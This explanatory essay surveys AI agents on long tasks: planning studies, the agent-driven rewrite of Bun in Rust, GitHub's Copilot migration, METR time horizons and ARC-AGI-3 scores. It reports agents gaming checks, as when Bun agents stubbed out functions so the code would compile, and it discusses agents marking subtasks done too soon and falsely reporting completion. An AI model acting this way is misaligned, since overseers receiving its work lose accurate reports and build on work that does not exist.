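Replanning solved the most tasks here, but fixed plans worked more reliably on the tasks they solved. The differences are small in absolute terms, since 9.5% is 15 tasks and 7.6% is 12. Qwen 2.5 VL did best with checklist plans, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly did best with narrative ones. When GPT-4.1 mini planned for Gemini, the pair solved 10.7% of tasks at least once, the highest figure in the study. However, the pair's overall success rate of about 5% was slightly lower than Gemini's when it followed its own narrative plans.

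Together, the planning agents solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once. Some of these tasks may simply have needed more tries, so Zambrano and colleagues seem to go too far in attributing the successes to planning. They ran each of 39 combinations of models and plans five times, making 195 attempts per task, compared with 25 without plans. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 25 attempts about 60% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 195 attempts about 98% of the time. The comparison with replanning also changed more than whether the plan could be revised, because the replanning agent both planned and acted, while the fixed plans went to a separate run that only had to act.

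The study used a single benchmark and models that were small and old by late 2026, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. Its more useful finding is that the same model can do better or worse depending on how someone words the plan.

### How agents rewrote Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job in enough detail to separate the agents' work from Sumner's own. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Memory mistakes had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. The language Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

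Agents translated the program in 11 days in May 2026, using AI that would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He isn't neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Sumner chose the goal. He also decided to translate the whole program at once and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible, and these two decisions shaped the rest of the work. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. At his request, agents also went through the program's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner read both documents and tried the process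 on three files before running it on all 1,448.

The work went through a series of stages:

1. translate every file;
2. fix the errors that stopped the new code from compiling (being turned into a program that can run);
3. get basic commands to work;
4. pass Bun's existing tests;
5. tidy up the code.

Sumner set the aim of each stage, and Claude wrote a workflow for it, a loop that gave small jobs to many copies of Claude. Claude wrote about 50 of these workflows. In a typical loop, one Claude wrote some code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a connection to a software library to close later but released the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled, but it would have crashed Bun if a reviewer had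 not caught the mistake.

At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the project. About two minutes into the full translation, they began interfering with each other's work. One agent set aside unsaved changes in the shared files, another restored some of them, and then an agent discarded changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands that caused this.

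Sumner stepped in again at the second stage. Agents that had been told to make all the code compile replaced troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours the agents stopped doing both. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems like these. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of fixing the code by hand.

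The agents translated up to 1,300 lines a minute, but when they finished, "absolutely none of it worked yet", Sumner writes. He wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages, but some depended on each other in circles, so none of those could be built first. He split the job once it had proved too hard, much as ADaPT would have, using one workflow to decide where the interdependent code should go and another to move it. Moving the code exposed about 16,000 errors, which the harness sorted by package and distributed among the agents. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's record of changes, found that the agents got the packages to compile individually and in tiers.

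Bun already had tests for judging the Rust version. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check it exactly as they had checked the Zig version. On one Linux system, there were more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Once everything passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, tried some commands himself and accepted the new code into the main project.

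He held back a public release at that point, but Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any released version. According to Sumner, the rewrite broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

Sumner's role was between that of a parent who calls out every job when a child tidies the kitchen and that of a parent who gives one instruction and goes out. Sumner chose the order of the jobs, agreed the rules with the agents and stayed to watch. The agents worked out how to do each job, and did more work than one person could have done in the time.

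### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, which hosts software projects, took a different approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. This software is itself a harness that manages sessions, tools and calls to models. The team wanted to build it directly into other programs, which was difficult in TypeScript, its original language. The engineer who led the project says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

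Toub's team replaced the program one component at a time. Old and new parts ran together, and the team shipped 135 releases during the work, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Sumner had rejected this approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old parts to the new. But it also meant each new component had to work within a program people were already using, so the team never had to put everything together at the end.

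| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | Sumner | GitHub's team |
| How people split the work | Into stages, each covering the whole program | Into components |
| Checks | Existing tests, the compiler, agent reviewers and Sumner | Automated tests and human review |
| Size of the job | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
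| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human time | One engineer, monitoring for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of Toub's time, plus his teammates' work |

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval). They averaged more than 6,000 lines of new Rust each. No human read all of it, Jovanović notes, so the team relied heavily on its tests.

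Some companies give the model a smaller share of the process. Uber's AutoClean system, which deletes old feature flags (switches that programmers use to turn parts of an app on and off), combines AI agents with a conventional tool that edits code by fixed rules. A separate system checks each change, and then people on the team that owns the code review it. *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that AutoClean has removed more than 16,000 flags, along with over a million lines of code.

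All three projects started with a clear definition of what the software should do, which most work lacks. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program specifies what the new one should do. Sumner's agents, for example, did not have to work out what Bun was for. Somebody building a new product, like the parent who wants a sign-up page, has to decide how it should feel to use, or whether a feature should exist at all, and no test suite can settle that in advance.

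### Where the process goes wrong

Agents commonly lose requirements, build parts that don't fit together, stop early, or report that they have finished when they haven't. It is harder to establish how often each failure happens. Zambrano and colleagues read records of their replanning agents and found that the agents often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too soon, but they didn't count the cases. Sumner's count of 19 faults includes only those that got past the reviewers and the tests.

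An agent may leave out requirements each time it briefs another. These small losses compound, as errors do in a long puzzle. If each of 20 requirements has a 99% chance of being passed on at each of three hand-overs, all 20 reach the last agent only about 55% of the time. Written guides like Sumner's help because every agent reads the same original instead of a summary of a summary.

A requirement can also get lost between stages. While translating the part of Bun that stores long filenames, an agent set a block size of 64 where the original had 2,048. It left a comment that this was a placeholder for a later stage to replace, but the later stage never replaced it. The tests didn't catch the mistake, which lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed when real projects reached the new limit.

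Sub-agents that can't see each other's work may make reasonable choices that conflict. In the Bun project, for example, agents collided when they saved or discarded changes, which is normal for a programmer working alone. Fixed interfaces and separate workspaces help, but Sumner didn't have enough disk space to give all 64 agents their own workspace.

A part can also look right but behave differently in a new system. Most of the 19 faults in Bun came from code that reads the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. In one case, a check in the Zig code also updated a list of files. The translation used a kind of check that Rust removes from the finished product to save time, so the update was lost too. The feature worked in the developers' test version but broke in the version meant for users. Engineer's Codex warns more generally that hidden behaviour in the old system is "exactly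 what agents miss".

An agent may stop early because it has satisfied the wording of a subgoal without doing the work behind it. The stubs in the Bun project made the code compile, which was literally what Sumner had asked for. A child who tidies a bedroom by pushing everything under the bed is doing the same thing. Whoever sets a subgoal therefore has to choose a measure that shortcuts won't satisfy. In Bun's case, a stub that compiled would still have had to pass the tests.

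*False reports of completion* do more damage than stopping early, because the person or main agent receiving the report will build on work that doesn't exist. The report may be an honest mistake, as when a test command runs no tests and so shows no failures. The remedy is to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. That is why Sumner still checked that no tests had been skipped after seeing every test pass.

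## How large a task can an AI system finish unaided?

Sumner watched the Bun agents for most of 11 days and corrected them when they went wrong, so the rewrite can't show how much agents can finish unaided. METR, a research non-profit, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours of human work, which agents usually do several times faster.

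### How METR gets its hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has an automatic way to score the result. These five show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
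| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing share trades run about 30 times faster by writing special code for graphics chips |

A ten-year-old could probably answer the Wikipedia question and might pick out the shell script by its name. Hardly any child could do the three longer tasks. Models from early 2025 could already finish some tasks that took professionals more than four hours, so children are behind AI systems on this kind of work.

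METR measured how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it, except for the very shortest tasks, which its own staff timed. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

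Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Success became rarer as tasks got longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives *h*, the time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1, so *p* is one half whatever the value of *β*.

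The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply that *β* was close to 1, and the formula then simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). For a model with a horizon of exactly one hour, it gives:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
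| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Because success falls so gradually as tasks get longer, requiring modestly higher reliability means limiting the model to much shorter tasks. At 99% reliability, the same model could handle only tasks of about 36 seconds, if the curve held that far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

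The gradual fall is partly due to errors compounding over a long task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. But if the risk of a fatal mistake were the same for every minute of human work a task requires, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and the measured gap is wider. Tasks of equal length also differ in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

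In the kitchen example's terms, METR sets the goal and checks the final result, while the agent chooses the steps and decides when to stop. The steps must also depend on each other. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

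### From one hour to 27

The horizon has grown quickly since that first paper. The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which quotes METR's estimates.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
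| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

AI systems can reliably finish only much shorter tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years.

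A rough check supports the faster growth, though not the exact rate. The horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about seven hours by then, and doubling every 3.6 months would have produced one of about 47 hours. Growth may have been slower at first, or METR's new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones, which it had to change because they couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

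The trend in time horizons is more certain than the number of hours. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier expansion of the task set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR's researchers estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical ones. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

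ErnestScribbler also found a reason to think the horizons are too low. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which makes tasks that many people fail look shorter than they should. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A job that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take an insider 3 to 12 minutes, and METR advises readers to think of its task times as those of a new hire or freelancer.

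Tenfold increases in time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily among shorter and longer ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This mainly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2–15 minutes. Estimates for newer models still call for caution, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate as tasks get longer.

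### Real requests at OpenAI

METR chooses tasks that an outsider can do from the instructions. OpenAI has measured how agents perform on requests from its own researchers, which were not designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without any help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

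Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, which means watching for signs of trouble while a model is trained, but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the low figure as a stumble on core software engineering. The figure is surprising because METR's tasks are also largely software, but those tasks are self-contained, while OpenAI's serving code has to fit into a large system that people are already using.

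The overall figure is also lower than METR's results would suggest. On the simple curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents managed about half that rate. The comparison is rough because the models weren't necessarily the same and OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person. Still, much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since METR's instructions have to spell out things that a researcher's request can leave out because a colleague would know them.

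OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains how the company made similar estimates earlier in the year. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Success on longer tasks therefore usually involved human oversight, much as it did in the Bun rewrite.

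The success rate also depends on which jobs researchers hand over. They may keep back jobs they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the rate, or try harder jobs as the agents improve, which would lower it. OpenAI says that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement. Researchers seem to have found the agents useful despite the failures, since the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 worth of AI in mid-August to $2,400 worth in October, at list prices.

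OpenAI delegated very little high-level planning to the agents. When it sorted their output by type of work, deciding what to work on made up a minimal share throughout the period. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

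### Work without an answer key

METR's latest set of tasks includes some that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score work, so these results from late 2026 may not last.

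METR (2026) found the same unevenness in a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, a more powerful Anthropic model. METR judged Mythos substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

One explanation is how developers train models. They can automatically reward a model millions of times for code that runs or a correct calculation. They can't easily do this when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to show, as with choosing a new research direction.

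In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features of real work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point lowered AI systems' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

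Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved just as fast on them as on the cleaner ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups over about two years. All of METR's tasks were much less messy than writing a research paper, so the pattern may not hold for messier work.

People who share METR's chart often ignore that range. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes posts about the chart for implying or stating that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR also rejects this reading, noting that most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no program can score.

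Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A single employer's tasks can't represent all office work, but this is strong evidence that a horizon of more than a day doesn't mean a model can do a day's work in any office job.

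Results also depend on how much of a job the test includes, as two benchmarks from autumn 2025 show. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took tasks from 44 occupations, supplied the instructions and reference files, and had professionals compare the results blind with another professional's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in nearly 48% of comparisons. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues took 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Newer models have since raised both scores.

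The freelance projects were longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work compared with about seven for GDPval. Many also involved images, sound or three-dimensional models, which agents handled less well than text. A client who commissions an animation needs all of it to work, so one corrupted file can make an otherwise good project fail.

### What separates high scores from low ones

Agents do best when they can check their own progress. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which Epoch AI lets an agent run a program without seeing its code and asks it to write its own version from scratch. Agents have completed programming tasks that would take a person a week. The agent can feed any input to the original and compare the outputs, which gives it an almost unlimited supply of correct answers. Bun's existing tests also let Sumner's agents check their work. Models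 still fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments, a far shorter job than rebuilding a program, so length alone can't explain where agents fail.

Feedback also has to arrive early enough to be useful. A coding agent can learn from a failed test within minutes that something is wrong, but a shopkeeper who sets a bad price may not find out until they see the accounts. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The system sometimes made up the address for its payment account, so the money couldn't reach it. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them.

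That trial used a model that is now obsolete, so it is weak evidence of how an agent of late 2026 would do. But it shows why running a business is hard to break into safe, separate jobs. Quoting a price takes seconds, and a single mistake does little harm. Over weeks, though, the agent has to keep its prices, stock and payment details consistent, and an error remains until something prompts the agent to check. A long coding task has the same problem, but it usually ends with a test that exposes the mistake.

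Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this kind of profile "jagged", meaning that a model performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at some that most people find simple. Putting children and AI on one scale is therefore misleading. A child who tidies a kitchen in an hour doesn't have a one-hour time horizon, because METR's tasks involve code and text, and most children would fail nearly all of them. An agent with a 27-hour horizon may still be unable to run a shop that a teenager could look after for an afternoon.

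METR's tasks mostly leave out the difficulty of dealing with other people, who can change their minds, withhold information or want something unreasonable. The tungsten buyers, for example, were customers, and a shopkeeper who gives customers whatever they ask for will go broke. Even cooperative people are hard for an agent to work with when they have to supervise it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial products, Operator and Manus. Each person did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and working out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

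Most of them completed the tasks, because the researchers had deliberately chosen simple ones. But the agents produced more messages than people could comfortably follow, relied on trust they had not yet earned, and didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved. Both products are old by the standards of late 2026, but the tasks would still be awkward for a newer agent because they have no correct answer that a program could check. Whether a holiday plan is any good depends on the traveller's budget and tastes, which the agent has to ask about or guess.

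## Can AI systems find the goal when nobody states it?

An agent planning someone's holiday can ask them what they want, but sometimes there is nobody to ask, and the agent has to find out by trial and error what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, tests this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026, when the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By November, a model had scored 100%.

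### A game without instructions

One of the games, ls20, shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions. Depending on the game, the actions include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The player gets no rules. AI models receive a short prompt that includes "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain what counts as winning, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report.

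The designers also left out most of the cues that people rely on in ordinary video games. The grids contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green doesn't mean "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as expecting objects to persist, things to fall and bounce, and some things to move with a purpose.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player finishes a level by carrying a symbol across a map to an object and changing the symbol on the way so that the two match. A new player has to work this out. They might press each key once to see what they control. When something on the screen changes, they have to decide whether that was progress. They can only guess the goal, act on the guess and see whether the level ends. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in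 the earlier ones.

According to LeCun, planning requires a world model and a cost function. In the Tower of Hanoi, the experimenter supplies both by explaining the rules and the target. A player of ls20 has to learn both from experience before planning.

### What a score of 100% means

ARC Prize scores players on how few actions they need. The game waits for each move, and only moves count, so an AI system can think for as long as its budget allows. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

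(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person keeps only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. The final score is the average over all the games.

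The squaring is meant to penalize blind search. The program that won a preview competition in 2025 learned which actions changed the picture and tried them more or less at random. It took 255,964 actions and scored 12.58%.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%, so a score of 0.5% means the model failed to finish most levels, however long it spent thinking.

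The human players were members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game finished. Nearly 500 people took part, usually about ten per game. They had never seen the games, had one attempt at each and got the same information as the AI models. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The standard was at first the second-best player on each level, but a single lucky choice could distort that, so in April ARC Prize switched to the median player.

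ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It dropped or revised any game that fell short. ARC Prize's figures for its 25 public games add up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Six of 13 people finished ls20, and two of 14 finished a game called bp35. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

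The median also leaves out anyone who failed to finish the level. An AI system that scores 100% is therefore about as efficient as a typical successful newcomer on every level of every game, which hardly any of the newcomers could have managed.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In spring 2026, AI models were far from being able to find an unstated goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never used that to work out how to win. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never worked out that it could copy the target pattern by rotating the container and then applying paint.

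The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Early success could reinforce a mistaken theory. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and never recovered.

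Scores then rose quickly. The July and November figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the September figures come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize released further results on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* for the technology site Paktechstan.

| Date | Model | What the model kept between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its last reply | 0.5% |
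| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | No private reasoning | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official setup | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning, condensed when long | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Its reasoning, condensed when long | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Notes it chose to keep | 81.2% |

Better models account for much of this. Opus 5 quadrupled the record within weeks, and ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. It also finished five public games that no model had finished before, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports.

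GPT-6 Astra went further by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules while it played, which gave it a world model. The model also invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that language models can't predict what an action will do, at least in a world as simple as a coloured grid.

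### Why keeping notes and reasoning matters so much

The two September results come from the same model playing the same games. The main difference was what the model could carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that one setup, the Standard harness, carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations (called compaction).

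Suppose a model playing ls20 works out on move 12 that a spot on the map changes the symbol, after ruling out two other explanations. If it writes down only "moved left", then on move 13 it can see the new picture but no longer has its earlier reasoning. It may have to test the two rejected explanations again. Each test uses an action, and a model that doubles its actions loses three quarters of the credit. It may also interpret the same evidence differently the second time and drop an idea that was right.

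Frames take up a lot of space in the context window. One frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one token, 50 frames fill more than 200,000 tokens, and something then has to be removed. Dropping the oldest frames removes the evidence for rules that the model learned on the first level and needs on later ones. A good summary records those rules so that the frames can be dropped.

ARC Prize also ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and those results support this explanation:

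| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning before each move raised Astra's score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to recover things it had already worked out, or to write better notes. The extra reasoning also lowered the total cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

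### Is the harness part of the ability?

ARC Prize and OpenAI argued about this in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on compaction.

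The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's overall result of 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, but the two figures are probably for different games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that Sol had scored 13.3% on the easier public set. OpenAI's result is roughly triple that, so the settings clearly helped, but by less than the comparison with 7.8% suggests.

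ARC Prize had good reasons for leaving harnesses out of its official scores. A harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games, and the score then partly reflects their ability. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Human participants at the testing centre also get no such help, and a common setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three games, then tested them on other games. On one of these, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On the game bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without it.

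On the other side, a person playing ls20 remembers why they made their last move. If a child's memory were erased after each turn, failing the game wouldn't show that the child couldn't learn it. Programmers also use retained reasoning and compaction for many other kinds of work, and these settings contain no information about the games. Chollet largely accepted this, replying to OpenAI that general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers reported them along with the cost, and that only harnesses built for the benchmark were off limits.

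Chollet's line is sensible, but some harnesses fall close to it. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. Schema contains no solutions, but it imposes a method that the model didn't choose. The score is also a little inflated, because the team used the other model to rerun any game that scored below 80% and kept the better result.

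Two months later, Astra was writing rules and planning with them unprompted. ARC Prize had predicted something like this. Its report notes that step-by-step reasoning began in outside researchers' harnesses before OpenAI built it into its models. An ability that first depends on a harness may soon become part of the model itself.

Extra tooling doesn't always help. The team that won ARC Prize's first competition milestone in June found that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The same team won the contest in December, scoring 72.56% with a model that had to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It runs on an open model, tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules and ruled-out ideas in files, so they remain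 available after they leave the context window. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many small design choices rather than any single one.

The Provider Adapter is the fairer test for comparing AI systems with children, because it lets a model keep its reasoning, as every child can, and adds no information about the games. On that test, AI systems can find a hidden goal at least as efficiently as adults. The Standard harness measures a narrower skill, deciding what to write down for later, and models are still uneven at it. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with that harness and 97.5% when it could keep its reasoning.

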